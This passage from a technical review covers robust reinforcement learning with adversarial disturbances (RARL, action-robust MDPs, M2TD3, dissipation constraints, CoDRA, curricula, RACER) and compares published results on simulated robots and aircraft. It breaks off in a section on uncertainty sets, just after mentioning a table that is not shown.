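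The approximation also removes the guarantee that a robust MDP provides. An exact solution gives the lowest return that any kernel in the set can cause. The return against a learned adversary is only an upper bound on that worst case, because a better adversary might lower it further. A policy can therefore look robust because its adversary was poorly trained. Learning is also harder because each player's updates change the other's environment, which is one source of the instability covered in the next section.

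### The RARL algorithm

Pinto and colleagues called their method robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL. It trains the two policies in turn:

1. Run both policies together in the simulator for a batch of episodes, and record the states, both players' actions and the rewards.
2. Update the protagonist from its own actions and rewards. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times while the adversary stays fixed.
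3. Hold the protagonist fixed, collect new batches with both policies acting, and update the adversary from its own actions and the negative of the protagonist's rewards.
4. Return to step 1.

Each update uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far a single update can change a policy. Each player's update treats the other player's actions as part of the environment, so any ordinary policy-learning algorithm could replace TRPO. In the original experiments, each policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Training took 100 rounds on the inverted pendulum and 500 on the other tasks.

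The adversary has to keep learning because a protagonist that trains against a fixed adversary may overfit to that adversary's behavior. Pinto and colleagues also argue against giving the two players the same controls, comparing this to a student and an instructor fighting over a dual-control car. In a simulator, a designer can let the adversary act where the robot's own motors cannot, to target the robot's weak points.

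The five tasks use simple robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The table shows where the adversary pushes in each task and how each method's best policy scored in tests without disturbance (mean ± one standard deviation).

| Task | Where the adversary pushes | Best TRPO policy | Best RARL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (pole on a cart) | centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
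| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three-link swimmer) | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | foot | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

The limit on the adversary's force sets the degree of pessimism. Pinto and colleagues aim to raise the average of the worst returns, for example the worst 10%, and treat the force limit as a substitute for that percentage, because a stronger adversary makes the protagonist train on worse outcomes. They do not derive which force corresponds to which percentage, and a push that barely moves a heavy robot may topple a light one, so designers still tune the limit by hand. *UACER* (2025), a recent method of the same type, limits the force to keep the policy from collapsing during training and sets a different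 limit for each task.

The adversary's learned forces make physical sense. When the cart stands still and the pole leans, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart moves fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of the cart's motion, so the protagonist has to speed up further to stay under the pole and may run off the track. A push the other way would be easier to counter, because the cart could slow down. On Hopper, the adversary pushes horizontally against the motion while the robot is in the air. Once the foot touches the ground, the adversary pushes it upward, which reduces friction.

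### The original experiments

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with each method, starting from different random initial networks. In tests without disturbances, the two methods did about equally well on the pendulum, which is an easy task. On the other four tasks, the RARL policies scored higher on average.

RARL's best policy scored 7% higher than the best policy from ordinary training on HalfCheetah and 8% higher on Walker2d, but about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL still raised the average score on Swimmer and Hopper, which suggests that it mainly reduced the number of poor training runs on those tasks. Scores on Hopper also varied much less between runs. The claim that RARL beats ordinary training even when tested without an adversary therefore holds for average scores on four tasks and for the best policy on two.

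For the first robustness test, the researchers froze each trained policy and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies kept more of their reward than the other policies did. This is weak evidence of general robustness because the RARL policies had already trained against similar adversaries.

The tests with changed mass and friction are more informative, because the adversary had applied only forces in training. These tests varied the mass of the pendulum's pole and of the torso in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They also varied friction for the last three. The TRPO policies lost much of their reward when friction differed from its training value, while the RARL policies lost less. When mass and friction changed together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL scored higher for most combinations. These results support the idea that forces can stand in for errors in a simulator's physics,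 at least for these two parameters. But the only comparison was with ordinary TRPO, so the experiments don't show whether an adversary works better than randomising mass and friction during training.

### Adversaries that change the action

An adversary can also act through the robot's own motors, as in the two models by Tessler and colleagues introduced earlier. In the probabilistic action robust MDP (PR-MDP), the adversary's action replaces the protagonist's with probability α. The noisy action robust MDP (NR-MDP) instead blends the two actions, with weight α on the adversary's.

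*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) treats RARL and the NR-MDP as the same game with different limits on the adversary. RARL restricts the adversary to a set of permitted forces, while the NR-MDP restricts it through the weight on its action.

The PR-MDP is much simpler to solve, because its Bellman equation separates into two parts:

v(s) = (1 − α) × max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ] + α × min over b of [ r(s, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′) ]

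The protagonist's best action in a state does not depend on what the adversary would do there, so the protagonist gains nothing from choosing at random. The adversary affects the protagonist's choice only through the values v. States where one wrong action would greatly reduce the return, such as those next to a ledge, get lower values, so the policy avoids them.

Replacing an action with probability α moves at most α of the probability in any row of the transition kernel, so the PR-MDP's uncertainty set also lies inside the total-variation ball of radius α around the nominal kernel. The set is usually much smaller than the ball, because the adversary can move probability only to states that some available action could reach, whereas the ball allows moves to any state.

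In an NR-MDP, by contrast, the protagonist may need to choose at random. Suppose that actions range from −1 to 1, that α is 1/2 and that the reward is the square of the executed action. If the protagonist always takes the same action, the adversary takes the opposite one, so the executed action and the reward are both 0. If the protagonist instead picks −1 or 1 by tossing a coin that the adversary cannot see, its expected reward is at least 1/4.

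Tessler and colleagues prove that a procedure much like RARL's converges to the equilibrium for the PR-MDP. The procedure computes the protagonist's best response to the current adversary, moves the adversary towards the actions that look worst for the protagonist, and repeats. The proof assumes finitely many states and an exact best response in each round. Their practical version is based on DDPG, which trains a deterministic policy network together with a critic, a network that estimates the return of each action. The optimal policy for the NR-MDP may be random, so a deterministic network can miss it even with perfect training.

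Tessler and colleagues tuned the PR-MDP and NR-MDP versions on Hopper with values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, and tested the policies at masses not used in training. The PR-MDP version did best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, while the NR-MDP version showed no clear pattern. With α = 0.1, both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most of the other MuJoCo tasks. On the inverted pendulum, however, the PR-MDP policy did worse than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that the settings chosen on Hopper may not suit the pendulum, or that an adversary this strong makes it impossible to balance the pole.

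In another test, performance fell when the adversary got more updates per round than the protagonist, although in theory it should not matter for a PR-MDP which player gets more. This may be because the protagonist then received fewer updates in total.

The main advantage of action-robust training is that a designer chooses only α instead of listing every physical parameter that might change. The disadvantage is that many disturbances do not resemble wrong actions. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes these methods as better suited to uncertainty about actions than to lasting changes in the dynamics.

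### Searching for the worst simulator settings

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M2TD3, which searches directly over the simulator's physical parameters. M2TD3 extends TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. The designer gives a range for each uncertain parameter, such as the mass of a pole, and the algorithm looks for the values in those ranges at which the policy performs worst. These values, written ω, stay fixed for a whole episode, which suits a factory whose robots differ slightly from one another but do not change while they work.

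M2TD3's critic takes ω as an input along with the state and the action, so the algorithm needs no adversary network. Once trained, the critic can estimate how the return would change if the pole were slightly heavier. Each update adjusts ω to lower the estimated return and simultaneously adjusts the policy to raise it, whereas RARL alternates between long phases of training for each player.

A policy's return can have several low points across the range of ω. The policy might do badly with both a very light and a very heavy pole, and a search that settles on one would miss the other. M2TD3 therefore keeps five candidate values of ω and trains the policy against whichever is currently worst. It replaces a candidate with a random value if the candidate gets too close to another or is rarely the worst. On a pendulum with an unknown pole mass, the worst-case score was 822 with five candidates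 and 577 with one, though results varied widely between runs.

Tanabe and colleagues tested the method on 19 MuJoCo tasks with one to three uncertain parameters. They trained ten policies per task and measured each policy's score on a grid of parameter values. M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomisation on 13 of the 19 tasks, but a lower average score on 13. On the pendulum just described, M2TD3 scored 822 in the worst case and domain randomisation 318, while their averages were almost equal, at 966 and 932.

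Domain randomisation did better on both measures in the two tasks with narrow parameter ranges. On the narrow version of HalfCheetah, its worst-case score was about 6,760, compared with 5,270 for M2TD3. An exact max-min solution would have the highest possible worst-case score, so M2TD3 must have found a policy well short of the optimum. When conditions vary little, a policy that does well on average also does well in the worst case, and the average is easier to optimise.

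The same experiments included a version of RARL in which the adversary set the simulator's parameters instead of applying forces. Its worst-case score was lower than M2TD3's on all 19 tasks and lower than domain randomisation's on 18. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RARL, which used DDPG as its base algorithm. But M2TD3's approach also beat RARL on all 19 tasks when both used DDPG, so the base algorithm does not explain the whole gap.

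RARL did better in a later benchmark, *RRLS* (2024), which covers five MuJoCo tasks. Its worst-case score was higher than that of ordinary TD3 on all five, although its average score was lower on three. The NR-MDP method had a lower worst-case score than TD3 on every task. M2TD3 had the best worst-case score on four tasks, and domain randomisation had the best average on all five. Scores varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. Both sets of results suggest that training with an adversary does not reliably produce a more robust policy than training with random variation, and that much depends on how the algorithm searches for the worst case.

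### An aircraft with uncertain aerodynamics

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) applied RARL to a 4.9 kg uncrewed aircraft with a 2.1 m wingspan. The protagonist adjusted the elevator, ailerons, rudder and throttle to follow looping paths in a detailed simulation with sensor noise, control delays, gusts and a steady wind of 3 to 7 m/s. Its reward was higher for staying close to the path and lower for changing the controls abruptly or commanding them near their limits.

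The adversary changed the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and moments on the aircraft. The researchers used flight data to limit the size and speed of these changes, so the adversary could not jump from one extreme to the other in a single step of 0.04 seconds. Large changes carried no penalty, and in the example flight they show, the adversary stayed near its limits most of the time. The severity of training therefore depended heavily on the limits the researchers chose.

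For comparison, they trained other policies with random changes to the coefficients under the same limits. They trained four policies for each method and training length and tested each on 1,000 simulated flights. The test adversary had trained against a separate, conventional controller, so it favoured neither method and was probably not the worst possible adversary for any of the policies. The table gives the averages over each group of four.

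| Training | Mean distance from path | Largest distance from path | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes, 100 rounds | 4.76 m | 8.50 m | 6.67 |
| Random changes, 500 rounds | 4.94 m | 8.81 m | 5.16 |
| Adversary, 100 rounds | 5.83 m | 10.85 m | 5.56 |
| Adversary, 500 rounds | 4.21 m | 6.46 m | 5.01 |

Adversarial training produced the least accurate policies after 100 rounds, probably because they were still far from converging, but the most accurate ones after 500 rounds. Each of the four adversarially trained policies then had a smaller average maximum error than any of the eight trained with random changes, although the two groups overlapped slightly in mean error.

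Marquis and colleagues also trained a policy against an adversary for 1,000 rounds and compared it with a conventional controller designed from a model of the aircraft. The learned policy's mean error was 2.29 m with random changes and 2.77 m with adversarial ones, compared with 4.98 m and 5.96 m for the conventional controller. This comparison doesn't show how much the adversary contributed, because the researchers didn't train a policy with random changes for the same number of rounds.

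All of these results come from simulation, and four policies per group is a small sample. The researchers warn that other reward settings or problem formulations could give different results. They also report no tests with the unaltered aerodynamic model, so the study does not measure how much performance a policy gives up on that model to gain robustness.

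## Why protagonist–adversary training becomes unstable, and how the adversary is restrained

In protagonist–adversary training, the adversary often becomes too strong for the protagonist to learn anything from it. The resulting policy does badly even when nothing disturbs it. It can look conservative, but the cause is a failure of training, since a better method could have found a policy that does better both with and without disturbances. Most remedies restrain the adversary, and some also change which policy the training aims for.

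### How training breaks down

On an unstable system, the adversary has an easier task than the protagonist. For example, when two poles stand end to end on a cart, almost any sideways push brings them down, while keeping them up takes constant, precise corrections. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that the adversary learns to destabilise such systems much faster than the protagonist learns to control them.

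RARL does not penalize the adversary for using more force. As long as harder pushes do more harm, each update makes them harder, until they reach their limit.

At that point the protagonist stops receiving useful feedback. Its learning algorithm makes actions more likely when they led to higher returns than others. If the adversary can topple the pole within about five steps whatever the cart does, every action gets a return of about 5, and the differences are mostly chance. Sparse rewards make this worse, because the protagonist may never reach a state that gives a reward. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, found that RARL did notably badly on a sparse-reward task in which the cart first has to swing the pole up.

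The states the protagonist visits show the same problem. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50,000 steps from the RARL training of a two-legged walker. In many of these steps, the torso was low and tilted and the robot was hardly moving, so falls made up much of the protagonist's experience.

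Training can then go wrong in two ways. The players may cycle through strategies, with the protagonist losing its defence against one kind of push as it learns to resist the next. Or the protagonist may settle on a poor policy that no small change improves.

Zhai and colleagues measured how this depends on the force limit by training RARL with limits from 1.3 to 5.8. They tested each policy on 100 combinations of body masses and counted the combinations on which it failed less than 2% of the time. On the single and double pendulums, this score fell sharply once the limit passed a certain point. Raising the limit made little difference on HalfCheetah, which is hard to knock over, and on Hopper the score fluctuated widely.

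### Failed training and genuine caution

Suppose the best policy for the nominal model earns 100 under that model. For some force limit, the exact max-min policy earns 80 under the nominal model and 60 in its worst case. If training instead produces a policy that earns 30 under the nominal model and 25 in its worst case, the nominal return has dropped by 70. Robustness accounts for 20 of that drop, and failed training accounts for the other 50. A better algorithm can recover only the 50, but a smaller force limit can reduce the 20.

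Adversarial training has failed if an ordinary policy does better than the adversarially trained one against the strongest permitted disturbances, as happened with M2TD3 on the narrow version of HalfCheetah. The opposite result does not prove that training succeeded, because nobody knows the exact max-min policy in an experiment.

Sometimes an adversary can make the task impossible even within its limits. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross. If the adversary can fully corrupt the agent's observations or movements on the bridge, no amount of training will produce a policy that crosses it. Their solution is to scale the attack to what each state can tolerate, as a later section explains.

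### What theory shows about alternating updates

Neural networks are not needed for alternating updates to fail. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with linear systems and quadratic costs, where they could compute every gradient exactly. One of their examples has a single number x as its state, an action u and a disturbance w:

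next state = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

cost per step = x² + u² − 2.0736w²

The protagonist minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it, so the last term penalises the adversary for its disturbances. Both policies are multiples of the state, u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Each step then multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is at K = −5.50 and L = 0.88.

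A natural starting point is a protagonist that keeps the system stable without an adversary, such as K = −4.6, with a factor of 0.63. But when Zhang, Hu and Başar held K at this value and trained the adversary, L kept rising until the system became unstable, because the adversary's net gain has no upper limit at this K. A steady disturbance of 1 holds the state about 0.41 away from zero, which gives the protagonist a penalty of 3.64 per step, while the adversary's penalty for the disturbance is only 2.07. Doubling the disturbance quadruples both penalties, and so quadruples the adversary's net gain. At the equilibrium value of K, the same disturbance of 1 would give the protagonist a penalty of only 1.17, so the adversary would lose by using it.

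The protagonist therefore needs to start out robustly stabilising, which roughly means that no disturbance can do more harm than the adversary is penalised for. Even then, the system can still become unstable if each player trains for too long while the other stays fixed. A second experiment started from K = −6.6, which is robustly stabilising, and trained the adversary to its best response, L = −2.56. When the protagonist was then trained against this fixed L, the system again became unstable.

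This time the protagonist was exploiting the adversary. The fixed adversary always applies a disturbance of 2.56 times the state, and the penalty on that disturbance is subtracted from the protagonist's cost. The protagonist can therefore lower its total cost by keeping the state large. At K = −3, the state shrinks by only about 3% per step, and the total cost from a starting state of 1 is about −54. As K moves slightly closer to the point of instability, the total cost falls without limit.

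Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that a different schedule works, in which the adversary trains until it finds its best response, the protagonist then takes a single small step, and the two phases repeat. If the initial protagonist is robustly stabilising, every later one is too, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium, with an error bound proportional to 1/N after N protagonist steps. In simulations, alternating single steps and simultaneous steps also worked from such starts, though some schedules with several adversary steps per round failed. The researchers could also repair the bad start at K = −4.6 by first adjusting K to reduce the largest possible ratio of harm to disturbance.

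*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the convergence of actor–critic methods, again in a linear-quadratic case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) changes the game so that one player commits first and the other responds. Yu, Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Game-theoretic Approach*, change the updates to account for the players' interaction at every step.

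These proofs do not apply directly to RARL. It caps the adversary's force rather than penalising it, so the disturbances cannot grow without limit. It is also hard to check whether a neural network is robustly stabilising. But the linear examples show that better gradient estimates alone are not enough to make alternating training safe.

### Charges and dissipation constraints

A penalty on the size of the disturbance, like the one Morimoto and Doya used, can also restrain a neural-network adversary. In *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Tian and colleagues, 2019), the adversary maximises the cost minus η² times the size of its disturbance. The designer has to choose η. If it is too small, the adversary can still overwhelm the protagonist, and if it is too large, the adversary does almost nothing.

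Zhai and colleagues constrain the ratio of harm to disturbance for both players. Their method, DICARL, learns a function F that plays the role of stored energy, and requires that on average

F(s′) − F(s) ≤ ½ (λ²‖w‖ − ‖r‖)

Here s′ is the next state, w the disturbance, r the reward signal and λ the permitted gain. This condition, called a dissipation inequality, limits the growth in stored energy to the energy the disturbance supplies minus the energy the reward signal uses up. DICARL subtracts a multiple of any violation from each player's objective, which discourages the adversary from updates that destabilise the system.

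With this constraint, training on the two pendulums tolerated stronger adversaries than RARL did. In the main comparison, DICARL handled 44 of the 100 mass combinations on the double pendulum, against 41 for RARL and 33 for domain randomisation over the same masses. On Hopper, the corresponding numbers were 38, 20 and 22. On the single pendulum, domain randomisation was slightly ahead, with 78 against 77.

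Zhai and colleagues also flew a DICARL policy on a real quadcopter without retraining. Its tracking error was lower than a conventional controller's in pitch (0.22 against 0.36) and roll (0.12 against 0.32) but higher in yaw (0.07 against 0.05). They did not fly a RARL policy for comparison, so the flight shows that the method transfers to hardware but not whether it transfers because of the constraint.

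The constraint acts as a soft penalty and doesn't guarantee stability. The proof requires F to be at least a positive multiple of the reward, but the network for F learns estimated advantages (how much better an action is than the policy's average), which are often negative. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) takes a stricter approach. It defines dissipation only for bounded sets of states and disturbances, so that a verification program can check a trained controller. One condition is that the state never leaves its set.

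### CoDRA's cost-to-disturbance ratio

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) avoid choosing a charge by making the objective a ratio. Their method is called cost-to-disturbance ratio adversarial training, or CoDRA. Let J₁ be the expected discounted cost and J₂ the expected discounted sum of squared disturbances. The protagonist minimises J₁/J₂ and the adversary maximises it. Taking the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference, ln J₁ − ln J₂, without changing which policies are best. The adversary then follows the gradient

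∇J₁/J₁ − ∇J₂/J₂

The first term is the proportional growth in cost, and the second is the proportional growth in squared disturbance. A larger disturbance helps the adversary only if the first exceeds the second. For example, a 10% larger disturbance raises J₂ by 21%, so the adversary gains only if the cost rises by more than 21%.

The protagonist follows ∇J₁/J₁, because the method ignores the protagonist's indirect effect on J₂. This is the same direction as in ordinary training against that adversary, with a different step size. CoDRA therefore affects the protagonist only through this step size and the disturbances the protagonist meets.

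If the ratio were used as written, the adversary could make it arbitrarily large by shrinking its disturbance towards zero, because some cost remains even with no disturbance. Lee and Lee add 1 to both denominators to keep the gradients from exploding, which also prevents this. But the effect of adding 1 depends on the units of cost and force, so the method may need more tuning than it appears to.

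CoDRA also gives no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it computes the ratio for one adversary, not the largest ratio any disturbance can produce. Lee and Lee say the resemblance is only a motivation.

The researchers compared CoDRA with six other methods, all based on DDPG, using 20 random seeds for each. PR-DDPG and NR-DDPG are the action-robust methods with α = 0.1. The tests had no learned adversary and used either a constant sideways force of up to 6 or changed masses with no force. The table gives the mean discounted cost (lower is better) on InvertedPendulum, where the training adversary's limit was 2.5.

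| Method | Nominal | Worst mass combination | Force of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 0.59 | 21.85 | 28.48 |
| DDPG | 0.61 | 19.40 | 28.76 |
| DDPG with randomised masses | 0.78 | 11.78 | 53.59 |
| DDPG with random forces | 1.45 | 39.23 | 41.01 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 16.67 | 34.14 |
| PR-DDPG | 4.24 | 20.28 | 43.33 |
| NR-DDPG | 8.17 | 28.73 | 34.66 |

CoDRA was not the best method in any column, but its gap to the best method in each was within the variation between seeds. Its nominal cost varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.92. Since the cost cannot be negative, this suggests that a few runs went very badly while most did well.

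The results were very different on InvertedDoublePendulum, where an episode ends with a penalty when the poles fall and the adversary's limit was 5. CoDRA had the lowest cost at every force.

| Constant force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

CoDRA never fell at forces up to 2. At a force of 4, it fell in 8% of episodes, while the five main comparison methods fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, which is beyond the training limit, CoDRA fell in 78% of episodes and the other five fell in 87% to 100%. The difference in cost at that force is only marginally significant.

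The mass tests on the double pendulum set each pole to half, equal to or double its nominal mass, giving nine combinations. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight. The exception was a light lower pole with a heavy upper one, where CoDRA's cost was 6.17, RARL's was 6.75 and PR-DDPG's was 1.65. Because of this case, CoDRA's average cost across all nine combinations (0.89) was not significantly better than the average for training with random forces (1.28).

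The random forces tested whether the adversary has to learn at all. On the double pendulum, training with random forces produced much of the improvement over plain DDPG, but CoDRA still did better at every force and in the same eight mass combinations. On the single pendulum, it gave the worst result under changed masses. That comparison is not quite fair, because the random forces had a standard deviation of 3 and exceeded the adversary's limit of 2.5 about 40% of the time.

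Plain DDPG's nominal cost on the double pendulum was about 30 times CoDRA's, although DDPG trained for exactly those conditions. DDPG had therefore not come close to the best nominal policy, so CoDRA's lead in this test reflects better training and doesn't measure how much robustness worsens nominal performance. The results fit Lee and Lee's explanation that restraint helps most where an unrestrained adversary does the most damage, but they tested only two tasks, and these differ in more than how easily the poles fall.

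### Curricula

A curriculum starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it during training. Curriculum Adversarial Training (CAT) raises the adversary's strength on a fixed schedule. Reddi and colleagues instead control how well the adversary chooses. In their method, QARL, it picks a disturbance b in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(−J(s, b)/τ)

where J(s, b) is the protagonist's return after b and τ is the temperature. Suppose one push leaves the protagonist with a return of 40 and another with 60. At a temperature of 100, the adversary picks the more harmful push 55% of the time, and at a temperature of 10 it does so 88% of the time. At very high temperatures it chooses at random, and as τ approaches zero it always picks the worst push.

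QARL lowers the temperature during training only as far as it can while keeping the protagonist's average return above a threshold set for each task. If the curriculum runs to its end, the final game is the same as RARL's, so the curriculum only changes how training reaches the max-min policy. It can therefore prevent failed training, but it cannot make that policy less conservative. A permanent penalty on the adversary's force, by contrast, changes the game and may lead to a different policy.

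Reddi and colleagues tested five adversarial methods on 15 MuJoCo tasks with ten seeds each. The table shows the average change relative to soft actor–critic (SAC), a standard algorithm they trained without an adversary. "Robustness" is the return when physical properties such as mass and friction are changed. MixedNE-LD adds random noise to the updates to escape poor solutions, and the force curriculum adapts the force limit instead of the temperature.

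| Method | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

The performance column is hard to interpret because Reddi and colleagues describe it both as a test against a new adversary and as nominal performance. The robustness column is clearer, and shows that a curriculum doesn't automatically improve robustness, since the force curriculum used the same adaptive scheme as QARL and still did slightly worse than SAC.

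In another test, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze while the adversary blew wind at it. The RARL policy got stuck on a poor solution. The QARL policy learned to anchor one leg on the ground and move with the others, and it could resist wind four times as strong as in training.

Other methods can weaken the adversary as well as strengthen it. Schott and colleagues describe one, A2P-SAC, that strengthens the attack when the protagonist is doing well and weakens it when training becomes unstable. In *LiRA* (2024), the designer sets a tolerable performance loss. If the loss exceeds it, the method pulls the adversary back towards its default behaviour. Otherwise, the adversary trains freely. The designer must still choose in advance, but a tolerable loss may be easier to judge than a force.

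### RACER and tests with a fresh adversary

RACER, the method of Wu and colleagues, weakens the adversary in states where the protagonist is already close to failure. It adds up several measures of danger into a risk score R(s). For the walker, one measure is how far the torso is below a height of 1.2, and it is zero above that height. If the protagonist's reward is r, the adversary's reward is

−(r + R(s))

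The adversary still gains when the protagonist gets less reward, but it now loses reward while the protagonist is in danger, so it has less incentive to keep pushing a robot that is already falling. In a test on the walker, this penalty gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring risk, while strengthening the attacks in dangerous states made training much worse.

With the risk term, the players' rewards no longer add up to zero, so the game's equilibrium need not be the max-min policy. RACER may leave the protagonist less prepared for disturbances that occur when it is already off balance. Someone must also choose RACER's danger measures and thresholds for each robot.

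RACER's other change concerns the critics. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Disturbances can drive the two apart. If one estimates 100 and the other 60, the algorithm uses 60, and large disagreements make its estimates too low. RACER therefore adds a penalty to the critics' training loss:

λ × (difference between the estimates)² / (4 × their average size)

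Wu and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, which seems to make the penalty, as written, far too small to matter. If the correct value in the example is 80, the two critics' ordinary squared errors total 800, while the penalty is 0.0005. The scores for different values of λ also follow no clear pattern. On the walker, they were 239, 264, 205 and 216 as λ rose from 0.00001 to 0.01 in tenfold steps, with standard deviations of about 50. Wu and colleagues report that the penalty makes training more stable, but unless their code differs from the formula, the improvement is more likely due to chance.

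To test the worst case, they train a new adversary against the frozen protagonist, as Pinto and colleagues did. This is stricter than testing against the adversary from training, whose weaknesses the protagonist may have learned to exploit. The table gives the mean return and standard deviation over five seeds.

| Method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
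| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| CAT | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER had the highest mean on all four tasks, but most of its leads over the next-best method were small compared with the variation between seeds. On the walker, its lead over RARL was about 1.4 standard errors. QARL, which did much better than RARL in its own paper, was ahead of it on two tasks here and behind on the other two. SAC scored 261 on the walker and 275 on the cheetah, but it faced no adversary, so its scores don't show whether adversarial training improved the worst case.

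These returns are only upper bounds on the true worst case, as with any learned adversary, and they still depend on force limits set by hand. Wu and colleagues capped the force at 1 on three of the tasks but at 0.005 on the cart-pole, because they lower the limit in highly sensitive environments to keep the protagonist's policy from collapsing completely.

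## Dependence on uncertainty sets and attacks chosen in advance

The designer of a robust policy chooses before training which set of disturbances to allow and how to search it for the worst one. If the real disturbance is not in this set, no guarantee applies. If the search misses the worst case, the reported worst-case return is too high even for disturbances in the set.

### What a guarantee covers

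Even within the uncertainty set, a robust MDP's guarantee covers only the average return, so single episodes can go much worse.

In the earlier example of the machine that breaks down, the uncertainty set allowed the machine's chance of working at the next step to be up to 0.1 below its nominal value, and the worst-case return from the working state was 7.19. If the true probabilities are 0.12 below the nominal ones, the return is 6.91, which is 0.28 less than the guaranteed value. Going slightly outside the set lowers the return only a little here, but an unstable system can fail abruptly, for example when a motor is just too weak to bring a leaning pole back up.

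The guarantee also requires the inner minimisation to succeed. If an algorithm stops at a mediocre policy but computes that policy's worst-case return correctly, the guarantee is valid, though lower than the best policy's would be. But if the algorithm misses the worst kernel, as a learned adversary may, the return it reports is higher than the policy's true worst case and is therefore not a guarantee.

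### How designers choose the limits

*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024), a review of robust MDPs, describes several ways to build an uncertainty set. The oldest, from Satia and Lave, gives every transition probability a lower and an upper bound. A later version by Osogami uses only one number, α, between 0 and 1, and lets each probability rise to at most 1/α times its nominal value. With α = 0.5, a nominal probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.2, but a transition impossible under the nominal model stays impossible.

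Other sets limit the mean and variance of a random quantity that drives the transitions, such as customer demand in an inventory problem. Ou and Bi consider these sets reasonable when the randomness comes from outside the system, as demand does, but hard to interpret when the transition probabilities themselves are uncertain. Total-variation and KL balls need only a radius.

The designer still has to find numbers for these bounds and radii, and one way is to use a statistical confidence region. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010), an Imperial College working paper with the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, uses a recorded history of the process to derive a region that contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β. The policy with the highest worst-case return over this region then achieves at least that return with confidence 1 − β. The region accounts only for error from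 limited data. It does not cover changes after the recording, such as wear in a joint, or anything the chosen states fail to capture.

Designers using a simulator usually set ranges for its physical parameters. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, scaled a simulated hopper's torso mass and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. For HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, the factors ran from 0.5 to 1.5 for mass and from 0.1 to 0.9 for friction. An engineer can compare such ranges with a real robot, but they cannot include effects that the simulator lacks, such as the bending of legs that it treats as rigid.

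In attacks on observations, a budget ε limits how much the adversary can change each entry of the observation. Researchers normalise the observations first, so a budget of 0.05 is roughly a twentieth of each reading's standard deviation. Studies of the MuJoCo robots commonly use 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, because earlier studies did. Reusing these values makes results easier to compare, but they are not based on any particular robot's sensors. A small budget also does not cover a sensor that fails completely.

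### A confidence region worked through

Suppose that an agent has tried each state–action pair n times, and that the nominal row for each pair consists of the observed frequencies. For a problem with S states and A actions, Ou and Bi give this L1 radius:

radius = √( (2/n) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ) )

The balls of this radius contain the true rows for all pairs with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 13.6. The last column of the table shows how far Nature can lower the probability of the best next state from a nominal value of 0.9.

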